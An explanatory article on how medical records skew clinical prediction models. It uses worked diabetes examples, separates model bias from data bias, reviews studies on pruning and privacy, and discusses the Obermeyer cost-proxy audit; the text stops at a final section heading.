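# Bias in clinical prediction models that comes from the data

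## How illness becomes a medical record and then a prediction

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of having a condition now or developing one later. Some models are scores that a doctor can add up on paper, and others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Many models learn from the medical records of past patients. Doctors, nurses and billing staff write those records while caring for patients, and what they write depends on who was ill, but also on who came in, who got a test and who was paying. So a model can match its records perfectly and still misjudge patients whose illness nobody wrote down. This bias comes from the data, and a better learning algorithm does not remove it by itself.

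### What the models are for and how they learn

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report clinical prediction models, distinguishes two kinds. Diagnostic models estimate whether a patient already has a condition, and prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later. Researchers publish thousands of clinical prediction models a year. Doctors use them mainly to decide what to do next, such as whether to send a patient for a further test or when to start treatment.

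Models also influence who is admitted to hospital. The pneumonia severity index, which Fine and colleagues published in 1997, helps doctors decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia or send the patient home with antibiotic tablets. It uses age, sex, nursing-home residence, other illnesses, pulse, temperature, blood pressure and some laboratory results to sort patients into five classes, each with its own death rate (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011, *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*). Health systems use other models to identify patients who need extra help. One such American model used the cost of care as a stand-in for need (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*).

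To train a model, analysts start with a table that has one row for each past patient. Most columns hold features, written X, which are the recorded facts the model uses to predict, such as age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses. One column holds the label, written Y, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict. The label is 1 if the record shows the condition and 0 if it doesn't. (Statisticians usually call the features "predictors" and the label the "outcome".) The training program typically starts with arbitrary weights on the features, then repeatedly computes a risk for every row, compares the risks with the labels and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. The analysts then test the model on rows they held back, because a model can memorise the rows it trained on.

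With enough rows and a flexible enough model, the predicted risks come close to P(Y = 1 | X), the share of patients with features X whose label is 1. But a doctor wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), where Y* is 1 if the patient actually has the disease. The table has no column for Y*, so the training procedure doesn't use it.

### From a symptom to a row of data

Denise, an invented patient, is 52, cleans offices at night and has had type 2 diabetes for a year without knowing it. For her, Y* = 1. A hospital group wants a model that finds people like her, and its analysts plan to label each patient by whether the record shows a diabetes diagnosis by the end of the year.

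Denise is thirsty and tired, but she puts off seeing a doctor for four months because a morning appointment would mean losing a day's sleep. A person with the same blood sugar and an easier job might have gone in the first week, and someone without insurance might never go. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) explains that where general practices keep lists of registered patients, analysts know the whole population, including people who stay away. Elsewhere, analysts may know only the people who came. Someone who never goes can therefore have a row with no diagnosis in one country and no row at all in another. Even among people who do go to a general practice, frequent visitors tend to have fuller records, according to *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (2025).

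The doctor then has to decide whether to take her complaint seriously. Tiredness can come from diabetes or from working nights, and the first doctor she sees blames the night work. Doctors take some patients' complaints less seriously than others'. According to Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), women are more likely to be misdiagnosed or not diagnosed at all when a condition's symptoms include self-reported pain.

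The record at this stage also depends on who enters the data. Some clinicians feel uncomfortable asking about patients' social circumstances, which *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025) lists as a source of bias in data collection. Family history can also be incomplete. Denise doesn't know what her grandparents died of, so that field in her record stays empty. A recent immigrant may have no documents about relatives' illnesses, and *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (2025) warns that such patients can end up with fewer recorded risk factors.

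Two months later a different doctor orders a blood test. Without the order there would be no result. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) treats the value as undefined when nobody draws blood, which is different from a value that existed and was then lost. Analysts often fill the gap with a code such as −1, and the column then records both whether a doctor ordered the test and, if so, the result.

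Doctors order tests for people they think are at risk, but the health system also affects who gets tested. Verheij and colleagues contrast the United Kingdom, where incentives lead to blood pressure readings for almost the whole population, with the Netherlands, where records are complete only for people with chronic diseases that call for the reading. Undertesting, which means testing one group less often than another at the same level of risk, enters the data at this stage.

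The laboratory measures Denise's HbA1c, the share of her haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. This widely used test tracks average blood sugar over roughly three months. Suresh and Guttag cite evidence that HbA1c levels differ in complicated ways by ethnicity and gender, so the same number may not mean the same thing in every patient.

Her result is well above the diagnostic threshold, and the doctor diagnoses diabetes. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) notes that for other patients, the diagnosis may depend more on a clinician's judgement, or on what the clinic can afford, than on standard criteria. Records can also suggest a disease the patient doesn't have or miss one the patient does have. *Extracting research-quality phenotypes from electronic health records to support precision medicine* (2015) gives the example of a patient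 who comes in only for a broken bone. Pain raises several blood pressure readings, so the patient appears to have hypertension (perhaps Y = 1 with Y* = 0). Nobody checks the patient's blood sugar, so the same patient appears not to have diabetes, whether or not that is true.

A program that searches for codes can find a diagnosis only if somebody has entered its code, and codes serve payment as much as medicine. Verheij and colleagues mention depression being recorded as "low mood" under the influence of reimbursement rules. The price of a treatment can also affect which hospital patients get a code. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) reports that patients who receive albumin, a costly fluid, are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis, while among patients on cheaper fluids only the most severe cases get one. Physicians' habits differ too. *Three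 controversies in health data science* (2018) cites a study in which some physicians updated the list of a patient's problems at 5% of visits and others at 60%. And if Denise had gone for her test to a clinic outside the hospital group, the code would probably have stayed in that clinic's records. *Developing a phenotype risk score for tic disorders* (2024) cautions that a missing code does not show that the condition is absent.

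Denise starts taking metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar. Her next test results look better than those of an equally ill patient who can't afford the tablets. Any model trained on later results or complications therefore reflects the effects of treatment as well as the disease.

Last, the analysts clean the table. They often drop patients with too little data, but sick people generate more data than healthy ones. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical patients by the anaesthetists' scale of physical health. Patients in class 4, who have severe illness, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. Requiring many results therefore favours the very sick and excludes healthy people, along with ill people who rarely see a doctor. Denise stays in the table because she has two visits on file, the minimum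 the analysts require.

So her row stays in the data: age 52, female, overweight, family history blank, two visits, Y = 1. A workmate who is just as ill, but whose doctor only gave her advice about sleep, has nearly the same features and Y = 0. A model trained on both rows will give women like them a risk somewhere in between, although both women have diabetes.

The data-generating process is everything that happens between the illness and the row in the dataset. Verheij and colleagues compare it to a food chain, where contamination at one step affects every later step. Both features (x) and labels (y) pass through this process. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) treat the imperfect measurement of both as what sets health data apart from other data used in machine learning.

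### Checking the model against the record

Suppose the hospital group tries its model on 1,000 patients whose rows it held back, and the model gives each patient one of three risks. The counts below are invented, but the share of illness that goes undiagnosed is realistic. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension have no diagnosis. No hospital would have the last column, because filling it would take a reliable test of all 1,000 people. For simplicity, the example assumes that every recorded diagnosis is correct.

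| Risk from the model | Patients | Diagnosis on record (Y = 1) | Diabetes in fact (Y* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 66 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 78 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 56 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 200 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Of the 600 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 30 (5%) have a recorded diagnosis. The other two rows match exactly too, so the model is perfectly calibrated against the recorded diagnoses.

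Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. If the hospital offers a blood test to everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, the model flags 110 of the 140 patients with a diagnosis, a sensitivity of 79%.

The third common measure, the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), concerns ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Here 140 patients with a diagnosis and 860 without make 120,400 pairs. The patient with the diagnosis has the higher score in 74,700 pairs and the two tie in 34,000, so the AUC is (74,700 + 17,000) / 120,400, or 0.76, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

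The same calculations with the last column show that the model underestimates risk in all three groups, and by the largest factor in the group with the lowest predicted risk. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 11% have diabetes, and the rates in the other two groups are 26% and 56%. Sensitivity falls to 134 out of 200, or 67%, and the AUC to 0.70. The hospital would count the 290 flagged patients without a diagnosis as false alarms, but 24 of them have diabetes.

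A line of arithmetic explains the gap. When no recorded diagnosis is false,

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, X).

The first factor on the right is the chance of illness. The second is the chance that an existing illness is recorded in the label, which requires the patient to seek care, be tested, receive a diagnosis and have it coded. In the table, that second chance is 45% (30 of 66) for the patients with the lowest predicted risk and 89% (50 of 56) for those with the highest. A model trained on Y learns the product of the two factors, and nobody can separate them using only X and Y.

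Testing a model on held-out records doesn't protect against bias in the labels, because the held-out labels were produced by the same process. Splitting the results by sex or ethnicity doesn't either, if the analysts still compare predictions with Y within each group. Such comparisons are ordinary practice. Matos and colleagues define a performance measure as one that assesses a model's output against an outcome label, which they also call "ground truth", a term that is too strong for a label like this one.

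### Two meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error, meaning error that tends in one direction and does not go away with more data. A scale that reads a kilogram too high is biased in this sense, even though the error is the same for everyone. In ordinary speech, bias means unfair treatment. Matos and colleagues include both meanings in their glossary. They also define "discrimination" both as prejudice against a group and, in the statistical sense, as the ability to separate the sick from the well, which the AUC measures.

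Systematic error and unfair treatment can each occur without the other. Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for harm that arises even from perfect measurement and sampling, because the world itself is not as it should be. If poverty gives one district more diabetes, a model that assigns its residents a higher risk makes no statistical error, even if the poverty is unjust. From here on, "bias" means systematic error, not unfair treatment.

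In their glossary, Matos and colleagues define statistical bias as a consistent difference between predicted and observed values, where the observed value is normally Y. By that definition, the diabetes model has no bias, because its predictions match the recorded diagnoses at every level of risk. A useful definition for medical records must also account for the 60 people whose diabetes is not recorded.

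## What separates bias in the data from bias in the model

Take a patient with recorded features x, and write f(x) for the risk that the model gives her. Her doctor wants to know P(Y* = 1 | x), the share of patients with those features who have the disease. The error in the prediction splits into two parts:

f(x) − P(Y* = 1 | x) = [f(x) − P(Y = 1 | x)] + [P(Y = 1 | x) − P(Y* = 1 | x)]

The difference between a model's prediction and the true frequency is the sum of two gaps. The model gap is the prediction minus the recorded frequency, and the data gap is the recorded frequency minus the true one. This holds for any model because the recorded frequency cancels out when the gaps are added. Model bias is a model gap that comes from how analysts built or trained the model. Data bias is a data gap, and it would remain however well the analysts did their work.

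In the diabetes example, the model gave 600 patients a risk of 5%. Of these patients, 5% had a recorded diagnosis, but 11% had diabetes. If all 600 had the same features, the model gap would be zero and the data gap would be −6 percentage points. The 36 patients with unrecorded diabetes now count as an error in the data.

### Gaps that add up and gaps that cancel

Suppose that 20% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors diagnose 90% of the ill patients in group A but only 50% of those in group B, so the recorded rates are 18% and 10%. Group B is small, so training pulls the model's predictions for group B toward those for group A.

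| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 18% | 13% |
| Recorded frequency | 18% | 10% |
| True frequency | 20% | 20% |
| Model gap | 0 | +3 |
| Data gap | −2 | −10 |
| Total error | −2 | −7 |

Fitting a model more closely to skewed records can make its predictions less accurate. Compared with the records, this model appears to overestimate risk in group B. Retraining it to predict 10% would close the model gap but increase the total error from −7 points to −10.

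Errors can also cancel in the data gap, which is the share of patients with a false diagnosis minus the share with a missed one. If 4% of patients with features x have a false diagnosis of hypertension and another 4% have undiagnosed hypertension, the data gap is zero, although 8% of the labels are wrong.

Collecting more data doesn't always cancel out random errors. Suresh and Guttag wrote in the first version of their framework that it does, which is true for a numerical label such as blood pressure if the errors average zero, but not for a yes-or-no label. If clerks enter the wrong label for 10% of patients at random, a true risk of 5% becomes a recorded frequency of 14%, because healthy patients are far more numerous and account for most of the errors. Random error in a feature also persists with more data, and makes the feature look less informative than it is.

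### Unlimited records and a perfect learner

A thought experiment helps tell the gaps apart. A perfect learner is a training program that finds P(Y = 1 | x) exactly for every x. If the hospital group had one, along with unlimited records like Denise's from the same clinics with the same habits of testing and coding, the model gap would be zero everywhere. Any remaining skew would be data bias, because Denise's workmate would still have no diagnosis and other women like her would go undiagnosed at the same rate.

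Suresh and Guttag (2021) open *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, the later version of their framework, with two invented cases that illustrate this idea. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. Her co-worker builds a model to choose laboratory technicians, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. His model rates women lower, so he adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because the new records contain the same kind of biased ratings as the original ones.

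In the heart-attack case, adding records fixes the problem only if the labels for women were correct, which the example assumes. If doctors had been missing heart attacks in women, the extra records would have contained the same omissions.

### Where the formula needs help

The recorded features can also be wrong, and the formula doesn't account for this. Suppose that 100 patients have the same result on a blood test. The test is accurate for 80 of them, and 12 of those 80 (15%) have the disease. The other 20 belong to a group for which the test reads too low, and 5 of them (25%) have the disease. If doctors diagnose everyone correctly, a model that predicts a 17% risk for all 100 has neither a model gap nor a data gap. Yet it underestimates the risk of the 20 patients by 8 percentage points and overestimates the risk of the other 80 by 2.

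The error appears only when one calculates the gaps within each group. If the table has no column that separates the groups, even a perfect learner will make the same error, so it is data bias, although the data gap calculated over all 100 patients does not show it. If the table has such a column, the learner could use it to correct the reading. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists mismeasured features, omitted variables and historical bias in past decisions as separate reasons why predictions fail.

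The patients in the training data may also differ from the people the model is used on. Suppose the hospital lends its diabetes model to a screening van in a shopping centre. Among hospital patients with features x, 11% have diabetes. Among shoppers with the same recorded features, 7% do, because many of the hospital patients came in with symptoms that aren't in the table. The formula then needs another term, the population gap, which is the true frequency among training patients minus the true frequency among the people the model is used on. For a prediction of 5%, the error is 0 − 6 + 4 = −2 points. The error is smaller in the van than in the hospital only because the population gap partly offsets the −6.

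The population gap is also bias in the data, because more records from the hospital would not close it. The gap exists only if people with the same features have different risks in the two places. If the shoppers differ only in being younger on average, and the model includes age as a feature, there is no population gap.

### Sorting the seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm by the stage of work at which each arises. Sorting them by the two gaps instead groups them by where the error is.

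| Source | What goes wrong | Where the error sits |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world is unjust, and accurate data reflect it | In neither gap |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few of some patients, or different patients | Model gap if too few, population gap if different |
| Measurement bias | Features or labels stand in poorly for what they should measure | Data gap for labels; features need a check within groups |
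| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups in which the same features mean different things | Model gap if the table identifies the groups |
| Learning bias | Choices in training widen differences in performance | Model gap |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the performance measure hide failures | In neither gap, but it can conceal both |
| Deployment bias | People use the predictions for something else | In neither gap |

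Deployment bias is separate from bias in the data and bias in the model because it arises after the model makes its prediction, for instance when a doctor relies too heavily on a correct prediction.

Aggregation bias is easiest to see in diabetes. Complications differ between ethnic groups, and so does the meaning of an HbA1c result. Suresh and Guttag conclude that a single model of complications is unlikely to be the best model for any group, even if all groups are equally common in the data. A flexible enough model could learn the differences, provided that the data include each patient's ethnic group.

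In the formal part of the later version, Suresh and Guttag write the pipeline as a chain of functions. One function selects patients from the population, others turn their real characteristics into recorded features and labels, and another is the learned model. Collecting data from more patients changes only the selection function. It probably won't reduce measurement bias, because the same functions record the new patients' characteristics.

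### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain why a model makes more errors in one group than in another. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For each group a, the average error is then a sum:

error in group a = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from x would make, because patients with the same features have different outcomes. Bias is the error of the typical prediction, taken over all the training runs, compared with the best possible one. A straight-line model of a curved relationship has bias. Variance measures how far the single runs scatter around the typical prediction. The difference in error between two groups is the difference in noise plus the difference in bias plus the difference in variance.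 (This is exact for squared errors. When the model simply gets each patient right or wrong, some terms need weights. Scatter can even help where the typical prediction is wrong.)

A more flexible model reduces bias, data from more patients reduces variance, and new features reduce noise. Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected errors in both unless it gets new information or predicts worse than the best possible model.

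Variance can be large. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on resampled versions of one dataset about reoffending. All 100 agreed about one person but split evenly over another, whose prediction therefore depended on chance. When they combined many models and made no prediction where the models disagreed too much, most of the group differences in standard benchmark datasets, none of them clinical, nearly disappeared. Cooper and colleagues also point out that models can all agree and still be wrong.

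For their clinical test, Chen and colleagues used the notes of 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The model used notes from the first 48 hours to predict who would die in hospital. It reached an AUC of 0.81, but its error rates differed across five ethnic groups. The groups' error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 among patients whose notes concerned cancer, and from 0.05 to 0.20 among heart patients. Group size alone can't explain the differences, because White patients made up 71% of the data and did not have the lowest error. Death rates alone can't explain them either, because Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates.

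Some of these differences shrank as the training set grew. To estimate what would be left with unlimited data, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to the error in each group:

error = α·n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training records, and the first term shrinks toward zero as n grows. The remaining term, δ, is the noise plus any bias that more records can't remove. In a separate task, predicting income from census data, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points. This approximates the perfect-learner experiment using an ordinary learner.

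Death in hospital is a good label because hospitals rarely miss it. The same analysis can mislead badly when the label is a diagnosis, because all three terms compare predictions with the label Y. Chen and colleagues state that correcting historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work. In the earlier example of groups A and B, 20% of patients are ill, but a perfect learner predicts the recorded rates of 18% and 10%. Its average squared errors are as follows.

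| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error against the recorded diagnosis | 0.148 | 0.090 |
| Error against the disease itself | 0.160 | 0.170 |

The model looks much better in group B when it is scored against the records, because doctors there record so few cases that a low prediction nearly always matches the record. When it is scored against the disease itself, it does worse in group B. A perfect learner has no bias and no variance, so the whole difference in error against the records counts as noise. The usual remedy for noise is to collect more features for the group with the larger error, which here is group A. The analysts would spend their money on group A while doctors went on missing half the illness in group B.

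### Does an algorithm only reflect its data?

People often defend algorithms, or blame datasets, with an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Everything a model knows about patients comes from its training records.
2. The training program treats every record alike and only reduces the mismatch between predictions and labels.
3. A well-trained model therefore repeats the patterns in its records and adds none of its own.
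4. So if the predictions are skewed, the records were skewed already, and the remedy is better records.

Taken literally, the first premise is too strong, because designers also choose the form of the model, the measure of error and when to stop training. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* (2025), a paper on the ethics and law of AI in healthcare, comes close to this premise when it describes an algorithm's reasoning as "precisely induced and driven by the data". The second premise is true of ordinary training, but treating all records equally doesn't guarantee that groups are treated equally. If a group supplies 1% of the records, even large errors in that group barely affect the average error that training is meant to reduce. The third premise holds for the perfect learner, but the conclusion is about real models, which are never perfect.

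Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, disputes the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects bias in its dataset. Her evidence is that changing the model while keeping the data fixed can change the errors for rare groups.

Compression is one such change. Engineers shrink a neural network so that it runs on cheaper hardware, often by pruning, or setting many of its weights to zero. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise about 20 findings on chest X-rays, with 30 networks for each of two collections (112,120 and 257,018 images). They then removed the smallest weights in steps. Average performance did not drop significantly until they had removed 60% of the weights in one collection's networks and 65% in the other's. But the rarer a disease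 was in the training images, the earlier performance on it tended to fall, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.93 in the two collections (1 would be a perfect match between the two orders).

That study used one pruning method. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) compared four, on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Under all four, performance generally fell more on rare conditions than on common ones, but the size of the drop depended on the method. Networks did best when engineers chose which weights to remove by their effect on the training error, and worst when they removed weights at random. The comparison is imperfect because the networks in the more successful methods also received training after pruning. Both studies concern rare diseases, and the results might differ for rare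 groups of patients.

Privacy methods provide weaker support for Hooker's argument in medicine. Differentially private training caps each patient record's influence on the model and adds random noise, so that outsiders can't easily find out whose records were used. Unusual records lose the most influence. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, trained models this way on intensive-care records and chest X-rays. With strong privacy, the AUC of a simple model predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.82 to 0.60, and the average AUC for X-ray diagnoses fell from 0.84 to 0.49, no better than guessing.

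Yet Suriyakumar and colleagues found no significant rise in the standard measures of difference between groups. They think the overall loss of accuracy was so large that it obscured any other effects. They did find that the records of Black patients in the training data became much less helpful for making predictions about other Black patients.

Hooker also points to the length of training. A model trained to reduce average error tends to learn common patterns first, so stopping early can lower accuracy more for patients with rare patterns than for those with common ones.

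A defender of the original argument can reply that a pruned, noisy or half-trained model isn't well trained, so the third premise doesn't cover it. They can also say that such models do worse on rare diseases because those diseases are rare, which is a fact about the data. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network trains on so many examples of common diseases that it stores them in many overlapping ways, while a rare disease depends on a few connections that pruning can easily cut.

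The reply is right about the third premise, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Some of the models hospitals use are compressed or private. Rarity in the data explains which diseases are vulnerable, but the engineers' choice of method affects how much performance the model loses on them. More records won't always help, since a network with too few weights can't store every pattern, however many examples it is trained on. So Hooker is right that a model can add bias of its own, and that designers can sometimes reduce it without changing the data. She adds that fixing the data is costly and requires knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the problem and having complete labels for them. *Bias in the Machine?* describes these conditions as "rarely met in practice".

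The data gap remains however the model is designed, because no choice of pruning method or training length can correct the recorded labels. The pruning and privacy experiments score their models against those labels, so they measure changes only in the model gap. Holste and colleagues also asked six radiologists to check 240 of the X-rays. The radiologists fully agreed with the labels for 55% of the images on which the pruned and original networks disagreed most, and for only slightly more of the others, 57.5%. (An image can have several labels, so some of these disagreements may concern only one finding.) To offset errors in the labels, a designer would need to know their size and direction, and that information has to come from outside the dataset.

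### Hard cases

Choosing a label is a designer's decision about data, and authors disagree about how to classify the bias it can cause. The standard example is an American model that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review, counts this as algorithmic bias, which it says can occur even when the data are representative. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* places it in the model definition and design stage. Suresh and Guttag would call it measurement bias.

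If the designers choose cost as the label for illness, the formula counts the resulting error as part of the data gap. Even a perfect learner with unlimited records would reproduce every way in which cost misrepresents illness. This doesn't excuse the designers, since the same records may have contained a better label and nobody forced them to use cost. The term "data bias" describes only where an error arises, not who could have prevented it.

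Having too few patients from a group is a fact about the data, but it can cause error in the model. Suppose the recorded risk is 30% in a small group and 10% among everyone else. Some training methods pull a small group's estimate toward the rate for everyone else. With 40 records from the group, such a method might give the group's own rate a weight of one fifth and predict 14%. With 4,000 records and the same settings, the weight rises to 96% and the prediction to 29%. The error almost disappears without any change to the labels, so it was bias in the model, even though the obvious remedy is more data.

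Suresh and Guttag give the example of pregnant patients, who might make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40. Although even a perfectly representative sample would give a model less data on them than on other patients, a larger sample would include more of them. But if the clinics that supply the records never see a certain group, even unlimited records from those clinics would include nobody from it, and a perfect learner would have to extrapolate from other patients.

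The checklist's example of "modeling bias" shows how easily a case can be misclassified. In one model of stroke risk, colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. According to the checklist, these are irrelevant to stroke but are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care. If people who see doctors often are also more likely to have a stroke recorded, however, sinusitis does predict the label, and even a perfect learner would use it. The bias is then in the data, and removing sinusitis from the model would not restore the strokes missing from the records.

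## When the predicted outcome is a stand-in for illness

Medical records don't include how much help a patient needs, so a hospital that wants to predict need has to train its model on something they do include, such as spending, admissions or diagnosis codes. A label that stands in for the true condition is called a proxy label. A recorded diagnosis of diabetes is a fairly close proxy for diabetes. Spending is a looser proxy for illness because it depends on how much care a patient gets. For example, the health system spent nothing on Denise during the four months when she was ill and putting off a visit to the doctor.

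A proxy can be far from the truth and still do no harm. If a health system spent exactly half of what every patient needed, ranking patients by cost would give the same order as ranking them by need. The trouble starts when equally ill patients in different groups have different values of the proxy. Suppose that patients with H chronic conditions cost, on average,

cost = a + b × H

where a is the spending on someone with no conditions and b is the extra spending for each condition. If a model predicts cost correctly in every group, then patients with a predicted cost of R do cost R on average. Provided that the equation also holds among patients with the same prediction, their average number of conditions is

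H = (R − a) / b

When a model predicts cost as a stand-in for illness, two groups with the same score are in general equally ill only if the health system spends the same amount on patients with no conditions in both groups, and the same amount for each additional condition. Suppose it spends nothing on patients with no conditions, but $2,500 per condition on patients in group A and $2,000 on patients in group B. At a predicted cost of $10,000, patients in group A have four conditions on average and patients in group B have five, even though the model predicts cost perfectly.

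### The audit of a cost model

The best-known example is a commercial model that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined at a large American academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Outsiders rarely have the data to study such products closely, but these researchers had the model's inputs, its scores, the label and records of the patients' later health.

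The hospital used the model to choose patients for a care-management programme, which gives people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems try to find the patients who would benefit most. Patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile qualified for enrolment automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received some background information and considered whether to enrol them. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply models of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

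The model used one year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, to predict total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The audit covered insured patients from 2013 to 2015 and compared 6,079 who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, whole sample | 1.20 | 1.90 |
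| Yearly cost, whole sample | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of the score | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Yearly cost at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |

At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Yet at the same score, Black patients' costs were nearly equal to White patients' costs, and if anything slightly higher. The model gap was therefore small and the data gap was large.

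The first two rows of the table are consistent with the explanation, even though Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than White patients, because Black patients also had 58% more conditions. Among patients with the same number of conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients. The difference was $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues also held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

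A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too, since it comes from diagnosis codes. If undiagnosed illness were more common among Black patients, the count would understate the true difference in health. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked laboratory results and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was higher by 5.7 mmHg and their HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points. The results cover only patients who had these tests, but coding practices are unlikely to explain differences in measured values.

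The audit could not determine why the health system spent less on equally ill Black patients. Insurance doesn't pay for time off work, child care or a ride to the clinic, so poverty can keep insured people away from care. Trust and doctors' behaviour may also matter. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Any of these explanations would skew the model's scores, because each would make cost a worse measure of illness for Black patients.

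### Changing only the label

If the label causes the skew, training on a different label should reduce it. Obermeyer and colleagues built three models with the same method and the same features, again without race. They trained all three on a random two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, they looked at the patients in the top 3% of predicted risk.

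| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total cost with chronic conditions as the predicted outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new group accounted for less of the total spending (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but almost the same share of avoidable costs. On predictive accuracy alone, all three models looked reasonable, with modest differences between them.

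In a different exercise from the same audit, Obermeyer and colleagues started with the 3% of patients the commercial model scored highest, of whom 17.7% were Black. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. By then, 46.5% of the group was Black.

The swap measures how much sicker the excluded Black patients were. It does not forecast what a repaired model would do, because it relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance, and every swap replaced a White patient with a Black one. The models trained on real labels reached 26.7% at most. The starting points also differ, with 17.7% for the commercial product and 14.1% for the researchers' own cost model on their test data.

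The researchers had studied one hospital, which might be unusual. After they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced future cost as the outcome to predict with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

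This is strong evidence that the label was the main source of the skew, since little else changed, but weaker evidence that patients benefited. The 84% refers to excess conditions at a given score, and we would expect some improvement there because the new label was partly a measure of health. The figure doesn't measure how many more Black patients got a place in a programme, or whether they became healthier.

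A re-analysis published seven years later supports the original audit's finding on race and also compares women with men, which the audit did not. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two regressions that use the original study's features and differ only in whether they predict cost or the number of conditions. The racial gap in the errors was 0.47 conditions smaller when the regression predicted conditions instead of cost. The regression trained on cost also overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and so ranked women too high relative to equally ill men. The regression trained on conditions did not have this gap. The intervals around these figures are too narrow because they leave out the sampling uncertainty from the original patients.

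### Was the model biased if cost was its purpose?

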